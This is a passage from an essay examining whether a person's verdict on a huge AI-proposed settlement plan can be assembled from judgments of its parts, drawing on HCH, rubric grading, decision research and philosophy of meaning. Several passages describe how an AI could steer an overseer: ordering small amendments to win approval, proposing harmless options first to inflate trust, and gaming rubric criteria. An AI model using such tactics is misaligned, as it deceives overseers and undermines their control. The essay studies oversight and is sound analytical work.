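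Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is harder to interpret. People imagined a game with a 75 percent chance of ending at once with nothing. If it went on, they would get either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, and they had to choose between these before the game began. Seventy-four percent chose the sure $30. Another group chose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, and 58 percent preferred the $45. But both groups had the same options, because the first group had a 25 percent chance of reaching the second stage, so an 80 percent chance of $45 there was a 20 percent chance overall.

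A helper who has to say what to do if the game reaches the second stage faces the same question as the first group, and a judge who looks at the whole game faces the same question as the second, so their verdicts may well differ. Unlike with A and D, neither choice gives less money in every case, so we can't tell from the payoffs which verdict is mistaken.

### Rating jobs, talks and colleges

Decision researchers have spent decades comparing two ways to evaluate options such as job offers. People can give each offer an overall rating, or they can rate its pay, location and other features separately and combine the ratings with a formula, usually a weighted sum.

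When options have only a few features, judging them piece by piece often gives about the same result as judging them whole. Fischer (1977), in *Convergent validation of decomposed multi-attribute utility assessment procedures*, found that the two methods gave very similar values to jobs described by three features. Reviewing this research, Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, reports Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan's explanation of why simply adding up scores for the features works so well. One condition is that more of a feature is always better, or always worse, whatever the other features are. Job offers fit this well because higher pay makes almost any job better. A tannery doesn't meet the condition, because it improves some settlements and ruins others.

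Ratings also tend to be more consistent when people judge the parts separately. In *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder (1992) had people evaluate the same options twice, and found less random error when a formula added up their ratings of the parts than when they rated each option as a whole. It made no significant difference whether the options had three features or five.

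Some of this is just averaging. If each of *n* ratings has a random error of typical size σ, and any two errors have correlation *r*, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n).

If the errors in the ratings are independent, averaging ten ratings cuts the error to 0.32σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one rating, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 0.10σ. But if the errors have a correlation *r* of 0.2, perhaps because the judge was in a bad mood all afternoon, ten ratings cut it to 0.53σ and a hundred only to 0.46σ. *Decomposition, interdependence and precision in multiattribute utility measurements* likewise concludes that splitting an option into more than about ten attributes adds little precision to the total. A judge who rates 100,000 pages shouldn't expect a much more precise total than one who rates ten large sections, although they might notice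 more.

Making scores steadier may also fail to help people choose. Cho had people rate six hypothetical jobs in four ways, from a single overall rating to ratings on twelve specific attributes, and rate them again two weeks later. With more attributes, the scores changed less between sessions, but the order of the jobs was no more consistent. Averages of many ratings tend to be close together, so even small changes can reorder them.

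A 1980 study by Edwin Cornelius and Karen Lyness also tested a mixture of the two methods. In the study, 115 workers rated their own jobs on 13 scales, then did so again three to eight weeks later. Some rated the job as a whole. Others rated each of its tasks, and a formula combined those ratings into ratings for the whole job. In the mixed method, workers rated each task and then gave their own ratings for the whole job. The investment firm Alpha Architect describes the study in *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013).

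The formula produced the best agreement between workers. Simple overall ratings were just as stable over time and matched the ratings of supervisors and job analysts just as well. The mixed approach was the worst on every measure. Alpha Architect reports correlations with the original ratings of 0.82 for the formula, 0.80 for overall ratings and 0.60 for the mixed approach.

This suggests that looking at the parts first can make a person's overall judgment worse, which is a concern for HCH because it relies on a person to combine answers about parts. The comparison isn't very close, since the workers had to rate a long list of tasks themselves before rating the job, whereas the judge at the root of HCH starts fresh with a few short answers.

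The US National Institutes of Health once refused to have reviewers rate grant proposals by separate criteria, because nobody had tested the method on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) therefore tested it at conferences in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. Some people gave each talk one overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. Raters who used the criteria agreed with each other more in four of six sessions, significantly so in three. For posters, the advantage was too small to be significant.

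Part-by-part ratings can also match a person's own choices better than their overall ratings do. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) asked people to rate colleges both ways and to choose between pairs of them. With ten colleges, the combined ratings of the parts were closer than the overall ratings to the order implied by the pairwise choices, but this advantage disappeared with 60 colleges.

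The same researchers had people evaluate job applicants to test whether people like overall ratings because they leave room for appealing considerations that shouldn't count. Participants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant facts about an applicant when they rated the parts. An employer who knows that charm shouldn't matter for an accounting job may therefore do better by rating the parts. Even so, participants in all three studies preferred to give overall ratings.

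Overall ratings and ratings built up from parts don't always agree, even about ordinary jobs. *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity* compared overall ratings from O*NET, a US database of occupations, with ratings built up from many specific activities. The two matched poorly, which the study gives as a reason to question O*NET's plan to rely on unverified overall ratings. Overall ratings were more stable in *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales*, which tested whether ratings stayed the same when raters had extra mental work. The correlation was 0.74 for overall ratings and 0.66 for ratings of parts. Morera (1997), in *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making*, found that the success of dividing up a decision depends on whether we measure it by agreement with overall judgments, by stability, or by an objective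 standard.

I put the most weight on the finding that formulas reduce noise when an option has a few features that don't interact much. But most of these studies measured consistency, and consistent judgments can still be wrong. For example, someone who never carries when adding will always get 28 for 19 + 19.

### Grading AI answers with a list of criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. Many researchers now use rubrics to grade AI answers that have no single correct form, such as medical advice. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of health advice. A model can then check an answer against each criterion, which makes the method cheap enough to use in training.

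The most direct comparison between rubrics and overall judgment comes from law, and rubrics did worse. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks of the kind lawyers do at large firms, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. An AI model wrote answers at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys scored some answers with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. They compared other answers in pairs and chose the one they preferred overall.

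The researchers then measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation. For three answers, it is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbours have changed places, and 0 on average if the order is random. The correlation was 0.908 for the attorneys' comparisons and 0.150 for their rubric scores. A single comparison favoured the better answer 67 percent of the time, while rubric scores did so 54 percent of the time. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring. AI graders showed the same pattern.

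This looks like strong evidence that experienced lawyers see something in a whole answer that the rubric misses, though the methods also differ in that comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one alone. The differences in intended quality also came from giving the same model different instructions, though a lawyer with over 30 years of experience thought them realistic. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) adds that a bare preference gives no reasons, which matters to a student who wants to appeal a grade. It would also matter when judging the settlement, because nobody can check a preference step by step.

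The gap between the two methods was much smaller for business decisions. *EuroExec* (2026) compared experts' explicit judgments of AI answers with the answers' scores on a rubric and on a checklist by the question's author. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau (τ), another rank correlation. Without ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs in the same order.

| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
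|---|---|---|
| Explicit judgment and rubric | 0.77 | about 88% |
| Explicit judgment and checklist | 0.67 | about 83% |
| Two experts' explicit judgments | 0.34 | 67% |
| Two experts' checklists | 0.43 | about 71% |

So the choice of expert made more difference than whether the experts judged the whole or the parts. The experts also agreed slightly more when they used the checklist. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), by contrast, people who graded students' economics answers disagreed on most of the separate criteria but agreed more on overall scores.

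Overall judgment is an unreliable standard in medicine too. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose the better of two AI answers, and all three agreed only 55 percent of the time. Choosing at random would have produced the same agreement 25 percent of the time. If a rubric's result differs from one physician's overall preference, the physician may be wrong.

The choice of criteria can matter far more than whether judges consider them separately. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), AI judges checked reports against six handwritten criteria. They passed 95.8 percent of correct reports when they assessed each criterion separately, and 97.9 percent when they read the same criteria as a single paragraph. They caught every flaw both ways. But with twelve model-generated criteria, they passed only 4.2 percent of correct reports.

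Part of the explanation is that a report had to meet every criterion, just as every step had to pass in Ought's experiment with film reviews. If ten criteria each independently failed 5 percent of correct reports, only about 60 percent of correct reports would pass all ten, though each criterion would look fine to anyone who inspected it alone.

More detail can also make grading worse. *DEER* (2025) tested AI graders on long research reports. The graders agreed with human experts fairly well when they judged overall quality or a few broad dimensions, but agreement fell when the researchers split these dimensions into many small items. Agreement was highest when experts added guidance to the small items on what to look for in each task. The graders presumably needed this context to apply the items properly.

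Somebody also has to choose the rule for combining judgments about the parts. HealthBench lets strengths make up for weaknesses, while *ClinConsensus* requires an answer to meet a coverage threshold. Suppose an answer meets 27 of 30 criteria but doesn't mention that two drugs could kill the patient if taken together. It scores 90 percent if all criteria are worth the same number of points, but fails if this warning is compulsory, even though the judgments about the parts are the same.

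Finally, an AI can learn to score well on the list of criteria. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports that AI essays got higher totals than students' essays, but it attributes this to what its rubric rewarded and doesn't conclude that the AI wrote better in every respect. If the AI that writes a settlement plan knows the criteria, the plan's total will be even less informative.

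### Small improvements that lead somewhere terrible

Rubrics split an option into parts. We can also split the comparison between two very different options into a series of small changes, and ask the judge about one change at a time. We then combine the judge's answers by transitivity: if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how judging options piece by piece can go wrong. His argument compares three populations, and the numbers here are added for illustration. A life with wellbeing above 0 is worth living.

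| Population | People | Wellbeing of each person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion, and 10 billion more | 100 for the first group, 40 for the second |
| B | 20 billion | 80 |

A+ doesn't seem worse than A. The original people are just as well off, the extra people have lives worth living, and we can suppose the two groups never meet. B seems better than A+, because it has more total wellbeing, a higher average and no inequality. So B seems no worse than A.

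But we can repeat this, starting from B. After 21 rounds there are 21 quadrillion people, each with a wellbeing of about 0.9, whose lives are barely worth living. The argument implies that this is no worse than ten billion people with wonderful lives. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels developed similar arguments about a single life. Four years of pain 10 percent milder than torture seems worse than two years of torture. Making the pain another 10 percent milder and doubling its length again seems worse still. After 50 such steps, the pain is about half a percent as intense as the torture, perhaps like a mosquito bite, and lasts over two quadrillion years. If each step makes things worse, this must be worse than two years of torture, but most people think it isn't.

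One response is to reject a step. Some philosophers say that adding people below a certain level of wellbeing makes the world worse, even if their lives are worth living, so A+ is worse than A. With the pains, there might be a point at which no amount of a milder pain is worse than the pain before it. It seems arbitrary to put that point anywhere in particular, but a judge could be confident that it exists without knowing where it is, much like someone facing an obfuscated argument in debate.

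Parfit later suggested that very different populations may be only roughly comparable. A+ could then be neither better nor worse than A without being exactly as good, so it wouldn't follow that B is at least as good as A. Michael Huemer, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, avoids this reply by making the original people slightly better off in A+, so that A+ seems plainly better than A.

Nobody can really imagine 21 quadrillion people or two quadrillion years, and I think that is a fair reason to doubt our reaction to the end of the series. Defenders of decomposition will therefore like Huemer's position that we should trust our judgment of each small step instead. But most of the later steps are also too large to imagine. After 20 rounds, the populations already contain around ten quadrillion people. The 42 judgments are really two judgments repeated 21 times, so someone who approves of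 the next round is applying a principle that seemed right for ten billion people, which is the extrapolation that raises the finitude problem.

Temkin takes seriously the more radical idea that "better than" isn't transitive. On this view, what matters can depend on which options we compare. It matters that nobody is worse off when we compare A with A+, equality matters when we compare A+ with B, and the losses of the best-off people matter when we compare A with B. If Temkin is right, no way of scoring the options can match all the comparisons, because rankings by score are always transitive. HCH would then have a problem even if its judge made no mistakes.

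Whoever chooses the order of the questions could also influence the result. Suppose a judge prefers A+ to A, B to A+, and A to B, and always keeps the winner of one comparison for the next. If we ask about A and A+ first, the judge picks A+, then B. If we ask about A+ and B first, the judge picks B, then A. An AI trying to get the judge to approve a strange settlement could start with a town the judge likes and propose one amendment at a time. Asking the judge to compare the first town with the last would be a good safeguard only if the judge could understand both.

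### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Many decomposition schemes have several people answer each question and take the majority answer. This can go wrong even if every person is consistent. Suppose three judges agree that they should approve a plan if and only if its water is safe and its clinics are good enough.

| | Is the water safe? | Are the clinics good enough? | Approve the plan? |
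|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The judges approve the plan if they vote on each reason and then apply their rule, but reject it if they vote on the plan itself. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general version the discursive dilemma.

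Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that majority voting shares this problem with every voting rule that meets three natural conditions. The rule must accept any consistent set of answers from each judge, give every judge equal influence, and settle each question in the same way, using only the answers to that question. No such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for the group. A group can avoid this by treating the questions differently, for example by voting only on the reasons and working out the conclusion from them.

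Perfect copies of one person with the same information would all give the same answers, so the dilemma couldn't arise. But helpers in HCH may see different pages or get the question in different words. People also change their answers for no obvious reason, as Cho's raters did over two weeks.

Suppose each copy has a 60 percent chance of saying yes to the question about water and, independently, a 60 percent chance of saying yes to the one about clinics. With enough copies, a majority will almost certainly say yes to each question. But only about 36 percent will say yes to both, so if the copies vote on the whole plan, they will almost certainly reject it.

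If the questions are factual, this can favour decomposition. Suppose the water is safe and the clinics are good enough, and each copy has a 60 percent chance of getting each answer right. Voting on the reasons then gives the correct verdict, while voting on the plan gives the wrong one.

It's harder to say this about values. Suppose 60 percent of the copies would accept cameras in every street and 60 percent would accept making debts public, again independently. Voting on each separately would produce a plan with both, which 64 percent would reject. Perhaps the judge is unsure, and the votes on each question give the best estimate of what they think. But if the judge has mixed feelings, the votes don't estimate anything, and it's unclear why the majority on each question should count for more than the majority against the plan.

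### Options nobody can judge whole

The gambles alone refute the idea that reasonable judgments about parts always add up to a reasonable verdict, since it fails even with only two decisions and about the simplest possible standard of success. The successes are weaker evidence for decomposition. Jobs with three to twelve features leave little room for the interactions that could ruin a settlement, and the advantage of rating parts had disappeared by the time people faced 60 colleges.

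Some of the failures would still be easy to fix in a very large option. Suppose on page 12,000 the harbour office gives up a 25 percent chance of gaining $1 million for a sure $240,000, and on page 80,000 the water office takes a 75 percent chance of losing $1 million to avoid a sure loss of $750,000. Each choice might seem sensible to the person who reads that page. But an AI that has read both pages can tell the judge that reversing both choices would keep the odds the same and make each possible outcome $10,000 better. The judge can check this in a few minutes, without reading the other 99,998 pages.

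This works because everyone agrees that more money is better. For the series that ends in the Repugnant Conclusion, an AI could point out that the last population looks much worse than the first, but the judge would still have to decide whether to trust that comparison or the judgments made at each step.

We could also test a scheme by having a judge evaluate plans of 5, 10, 20 and 40 pages, both as a whole and through helpers who each see a few pages. If the two verdicts differed more as the plans got longer, that would be a good reason not to trust the scheme with 100,000 pages. If they stayed close, that would be some evidence for the scheme. But a problem like cameras in every street might not appear in any plan short enough for the judge to read.

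## Whether an assembled verdict is the person's own

The judge has no direct verdict on the settlement plan, so anyone who thinks an assembled verdict is correct, or that it is the judge's own, has to say what makes it so.

One possible answer is that the judge's dispositions already imply a verdict on the settlement, much as a slow adder's dispositions for single columns are supposed to imply the sum, and a good scheme works that verdict out. Another is that the procedure makes the verdict the judge's own. Christiano offered HCH as a way to define a person's considered judgment, and on this view there is no earlier verdict for HCH to get wrong. A third is that the judge's values don't extend to the settlement at all, in which case the assembled verdict might be useful but couldn't be accurate or inaccurate.

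*On the limits of idealized values* uses Clippy, an imaginary robot, to illustrate the difference between revealing values and creating them. Clippy's programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" into a slot in its design, so its choices reveal a goal that anyone could find by reading the slot. If we improved Clippy's memory, we could reread the slot to check that we hadn't changed its values. The essay assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and wishes. A procedure that turns the tangle into definite values therefore partly creates them.

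### Why these dispositions and not others

Some of a person's dispositions conflict. Guardo says he may well be disposed to answer 5 if asked for 68 + 57 while on LSD. That disposition would be as much a fact about him now as his disposition to answer 125 when sober. Someone can likewise be disposed to do a favour if a friend asks politely and to refuse it if the friend is rude.

Warren counts only the stable answers that a person gives in normal conditions. In his Privilege Argument, Guardo asks why the dispositions to give those answers should settle what the person means when the person's other dispositions don't. Even if Warren has completely solved the finitude problem and the problem of mistakes, he has shown only that "+" means addition *if* the dispositions he favours settle its meaning, not that they do settle it.

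We can't reply that these dispositions count because they lead to the right answers, since which answers are right depends on what the person means. Favouring the answers a person would give in ideal conditions doesn't help either. If those conditions include a bigger brain, Boghossian's complaint about the enlarged adder applies. If they include only a long life and plenty of paper, someone who always makes the same mistake will keep making it. We could look for conditions that avoid both problems, but choosing them because they lead people to add would again be circular.

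Guardo thinks the most promising reply is to favour the conditions in which people usually speak. For huge sums, this reply needs composite dispositions, and he argues that a composite disposition isn't really a disposition. Having one is like buying the bricks for a house instead of the house. If a person would reach a different answer by working through the whole sum, it is hard to see why the answer their separate abilities could have produced should count for more.

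A formula that adds up a judge's scores for pages seems to give us only their judgments of the pages, because the judge may have no disposition to accept the total as a verdict. HCH does better here, since the judge at the root is disposed to say yes or no after reading a particular ten-page summary. But they may be disposed to say yes after one accurate summary and no after another, so we need a reason to count one summary and not the other before we can say that the judge approves of the plan.

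The same question comes up in ethics. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* points out that philosophers who explain moral facts in terms of people's responses rarely count all of people's actual responses.

Berg argues that conditions on dispositions can at best filter out mistakes, while the theory also has to explain what makes something a mistake. Warren admits that a few errors may get past his conditions. Berg asks what they are errors relative to, because on Warren's theory the dispositions that meet the conditions are themselves the standard.

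One of Berg's examples is a person who can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms", but believes they are different trees. On Warren's theory, "elm" then means "elm or beech" for this person, and they use it correctly. It seems much more natural to say that the person keeps making a mistake.

A judge of settlements could be in a similar position. Suppose they reliably call orderly towns fair, while insisting that order and fairness are different things. If their dispositions determine what they value, calling these towns fair is never a mistake, and a tree of their copies could correctly approve an orderly tyranny. If it is a mistake, something other than their dispositions must make it one. For elms, we can appeal to how other people use the word, though Berg notes that this gives up on explaining meaning by the speaker's dispositions alone. For values, a similar appeal would mean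 judging the settlement by the community's idea of fairness instead of the judge's.

Guardo aims his argument at theories on which a word has an objectively correct use, and he says less realist theories can escape it. Someone who only wants a practical way to choose between settlements could similarly favour the judge's sober answers because people seldom regret them. That is a good reason to follow a verdict, but it doesn't show that the judge had the verdict all along.

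### One plan divided two ways

Even if we agree on which of the judge's answers count, the way we divide the plan can determine the verdict. Suppose a settlement has three districts, each with its own water, clinics and schools. The judge rates each of these separately as good or bad.

| | Water | Clinics | Schools | Is the district acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Good | Good | Bad | Yes |
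| Hill | Good | Bad | Good | Yes |
| Mill | Bad | Bad | Bad | No |
| Is the service acceptable? | Yes | No | No | |

The judge might go district by district, counting a district as acceptable if most of its services are good, and the settlement as acceptable if most of its districts are. Harbour and Hill pass, so the judge approves the plan. The judge might instead go service by service, counting a service as acceptable if it is good in most districts, and the settlement as acceptable if most of its services are. Only water passes, so the judge rejects the plan.

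Both methods use the same nine judgments and the same majority rule, and a reasonable person could accept either. Neither is always stricter, because if we swapped every "good" and "bad" in the table, we would reject the option going by district and approve it going by service. The two methods give opposite verdicts for 72 of the 512 possible tables (about 14 percent).

With only nine entries, the judge can see from the whole table that just four are good. The methods would also agree if each report gave a count of good entries instead of a yes or no. But in a large tree, every report has to leave something out, and what it leaves out depends on where we divide the plan.

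If the judge already has a verdict on this settlement, at least one of the methods gets it wrong, but we can't tell which from the nine judgments. If the procedure makes the verdict the judge's own, we have to choose a procedure before the judge has a verdict. And if there is no fact about what the judge's verdict is, neither method is mistaken, but someone still has to decide whether to build the settlement.

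### When the procedure defines the verdict

*Epistemology of HCH* quotes Christiano's description of HCH as "our best way to precisely specify" a person's enlightened judgment. The essay argues that we can only ask whether HCH fits our intuitions, such as that a considered judgment shouldn't change without new information, and whether it is useful for aligning AI. We can't test it like an explanation in natural science, because there are no considered judgments in the world to check it against.

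Christiano had defined considered judgment more exactly in an earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*. Let J be a function that gives an answer to every question. Let R[J] be the function that gives the answers a person would reach after a few days of work on each question, with J to consult. J reflects the person's considered judgment if

J = R[J],

so that further reflection with J's help would leave every answer the same. If answers can be partly random, at least one such function always exists.

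But more than one J can fit the definition. Suppose a judge has no firm opinion about street cameras or public debts, but thinks that anyone who accepts one should accept the other. When they consider cameras, they look up J's answer about debts and give the same answer, and when they consider debts, they copy J's answer about cameras. A J that accepts both then fits the definition, and so does a J that rejects both.

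HCH may not settle on either. If the judge, working alone, would accept cameras but not debts, each added level reverses both answers, so the verdict depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even.

Christiano notes a similar problem in chess, where someone who doesn't realise that a game can repeat forever might settle on any result for it. The rules of chess make such a game a draw, but there is no such rule for cameras and debts. He suggests that if careful checking can't prevent bad results, we could concentrate on questions that don't lead back to themselves. The judge will then accept both if they settle cameras first, and reject both if they settle debts first.

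Some answers that fit the definition are plainly bad. Christiano imagines a "virus", an answer that leads anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are considering. He also thinks a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He hopes adults are different, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and have a few days to use the reply.

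*Epistemology of HCH* adds a stranger case, based on an argument by Joe Collman about debate. An altruistic judge might ignore the question and answer a more important one. If we asked about the colour of a fence, they might tell us how to cure a type of cancer, and by definition that answer would be their considered judgment about the fence.

We can call these answers bad only if we have some standard besides the procedure. Berg makes a similar objection to Warren, who can't admit leftover errors unless something besides the favoured dispositions makes them errors. Calling HCH's output the judge's considered judgment doesn't make it the judge's own. HCH therefore seems easier to defend as a proposal about which verdict to act on. We can compare that proposal with others and improve it.

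### Unchanged copies and the views they produce

Every copy in HCH has the judge's ordinary brain, so the judge at the root can ask about any step and get an answer from someone who thinks as they do. This is an advantage over "galaxy Joe", an imagined self in *On the limits of idealized values* with a brain the size of a galaxy. His ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that reflect complex patterns of light. He says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead, but he can't explain why to anybody with a normal brain.

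Still, the copies can do what we wanted an enhanced judge to do, which is read a plan that no ordinary person could take in. But no one person holds the view that results. The copy who knows about the reservoir may know nothing about the courts, and the judge at the root knows only the summary. The multiplicity problem also returns, because we have to choose how many assistants each copy has, how long they get, and what instructions they follow.

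A person can hold a view without knowing all the reasons for it. Passengers believe a plane is safe without knowing what each mechanic checked. Relying on other people about value seems stranger, since few of us would call a town beautiful just because a friend did. But a copy shares all the judge's tastes, so if it likes a square, that is about as good evidence as the judge could get that they would like it too. This works less well for the whole settlement, because no copy has taken in all of it and formed an opinion to pass on.

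Using unchanged copies of the person also doesn't guarantee that the verdict is the person's own. *Implementing our considered judgment* points out that someone could answer questions about very long computations by taking one step and asking J for the result of the rest. Christiano lists this as a strength, and it works for any computation that needs no more than a gigabyte of memory. But such a computation could presumably be a program with its own goals, in which case each copy would do a small clerical task and the program would determine the verdict.

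Whether the tree amounts to an enhanced judge depends on what the copies of the judge do. The verdict is most plausibly the judge's own when the copies make every evaluative decision themselves and understand what they are deciding, and least plausibly so when they follow steps whose purpose they don't understand.

### Three tests of an assembled verdict

We could divide the plan by district, by service and by year, and trust the verdict only if all three methods agree. This would catch cases like the nine-entry table. But the methods could agree because they all miss the same thing, such as a conflict that no copy thinks to look for. We would also have to decide which methods to include, because someone can always invent a silly one that disagrees. And if nine of ten methods agree, following the majority is another assembly rule that somebody has to justify.

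This test suggests a compromise in which the judge has a verdict when every method they would accept gives the same answer, and has none when those methods conflict. The judge would then have a verdict against a poisoned reservoir, but might have none on the trade-off between privacy and safety. This seems more plausible than saying that the judge has a verdict on everything, or that they have none on anything too large to understand. But nobody knows how many of the hard cases would have a verdict.

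We could also compare assembled and direct verdicts on the largest plans the judge can read. If the two matched on all of 300 randomly chosen 40-page plans, we could be 95 percent confident that they would differ on less than about 1 percent of such plans. But we would learn little from this about a plan 2,500 times as long.

If the two verdicts differ, it isn't obvious which one to correct. People choose better between pairs of gambles when they see the combined results, but ratings of jobs often contain less random error when people judge the parts. The judge's reactions to the whole and to the parts are all actual dispositions, so if we treat direct verdicts as the standard, we have to answer the Privilege Argument again.

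An assembled verdict might be the judge's own if they endorse the procedure that produced it. Perhaps their sober responses count because they want to live by those and not by what they say when drunk. But a judge may endorse two procedures that conflict, such as judging a settlement district by district and judging it service by service. It is also unclear why their opinions about procedures should outweigh their opinions about settlements. If a procedure they accepted leads to a settlement that horrifies them, they may reasonably conclude that the procedure was flawed.

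The timing of the endorsement matters too. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a hypothetical novel that contains no falsehoods or errors in logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may regard the book as brainwashing before reading it and as a revelation afterward. Someone who has worked with HCH for a year might likewise endorse it because the work has changed them.

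Endorsement can also give a verdict authority without making it the judge's opinion. Two companies can agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, and then have good reason to obey it even if both think it is wrong. A judge who endorses HCH could be in the same position regarding the settlement.

If no test settles the matter, the judge may have to decide. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that people can choose how much authority to give such procedures, and that what their hypothetical selves would want doesn't relieve them of this choice. The judge might read one summary of the plan by district and another by service, then decide which matters more to them. The verdict would then be theirs because they made it, though based on a very limited view of the plan.

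### Asking for less than a verdict

We might not need a full verdict. A judge could veto any plan in which they find even one terrible thing, such as a poisoned reservoir, without weighing thousands of features against each other.

The value of a veto depends on how many of the AI's proposed plans are good. Suppose the judge catches 99 percent of bad plans and never vetoes a good one. If one plan in ten is good, about 8 percent of the plans that survive are bad. If only one in a thousand is good, about 91 percent of the surviving plans are bad. The judge must also avoid vetoing too easily, because if readers wrongly veto one page in 10,000, almost no 100,000-page plan will survive. And vetoes don't help against dangers the judge can't recognise, like the anteater farms that Conitzer's ants had no concept of.

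The judge could instead ask whether people could undo the plan. They might build one district, live there for five years, and leave if they don't like it. The judge then doesn't have to value the whole settlement in advance. But the judge may need to understand the whole plan to tell whether people really could leave, especially if one office gradually gains control of the police and the courts.

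Living in a settlement may also change people's values. *On the limits of idealized values* describes hypothetical bliss-inducing machines whose users come to see time in them as the highest good. If a settlement had a similar effect, everyone might be free to leave but nobody would want to. The judge would then have to decide whether the residents had discovered something good or had lost the ability to see what was wrong.

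A stricter rule is to refuse any option that nobody can explain. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that people can't follow. They can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse it because they don't understand it. But refusing, he says, means "permanently foreclosing" many of the things their AI could do.

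We can write this cost down. Let *p* be the chance that an unexplained option is good, *G* the benefit if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Refusing gives up an average benefit of *pG* and avoids an average loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so it is better on average only if

(1 − p)L > pG.

If 99 percent of unexplained options are good, refusing them is worthwhile only when the harm from a bad one is more than 99 times the benefit from a good one. A plan that could kill a million people might meet this condition, but a strange bus timetable probably wouldn't.

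These quantities are hard to estimate for an option nobody understands, and an AI could make *p* look high by proposing harmless options first. Refusal may also leave people in a bad situation, for example if the settlement's future residents now live on land that floods every few years.

Experts could also help by only ruling out wrong answers. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has, but can still say that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this idea to measure how often an AI is right on questions that no single expert can answer.

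In their method, each question has *K* possible answers, and a different expert is responsible for each one. We choose an expert at random and ask whether the answer in their field is correct. If they say no, we record whether the AI avoided the answer they ruled out. If *q* is the share of such questions on which it did, an estimate of the AI's accuracy is

(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

For example, if each question has four possible answers and the AI avoids the rejected one 90 percent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 70 percent.

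A rejection tells us less than a correct answer, so we need more of them. To get an equally precise estimate when the AI's accuracy is *A*, we need

1 + (K − 2)/A

times as many rejections as correct answers. This is 3.5 times as many with four options and an accuracy of 80 percent, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20 percent.

On one set of medical exam questions, samples of 300 rejections gave an average estimate of 92.67 percent, while the full set of correct answers gave 92.66 percent. On another test, the average was also close, but estimates from three runs had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Yin and colleagues also found that this kind of feedback could guide an automated search for better AI agents. However, they produced the rejections from known answers instead of asking specialists.

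For the settlement, a hydrologist could reject plans with unsafe water, and a transport planner could reject plans with clinics nobody can reach. Both vetoes are useful, and neither expert has to understand the whole plan. But the method estimates how often an AI is right across many questions, not whether one plan is good. It also assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer, while two of four settlement plans might be good, or none. Yin and colleagues say that neither correct answers nor rejections can be reliably defined when the boundary of the truth becomes ambiguous. Whether a settlement is good may well be such a case.
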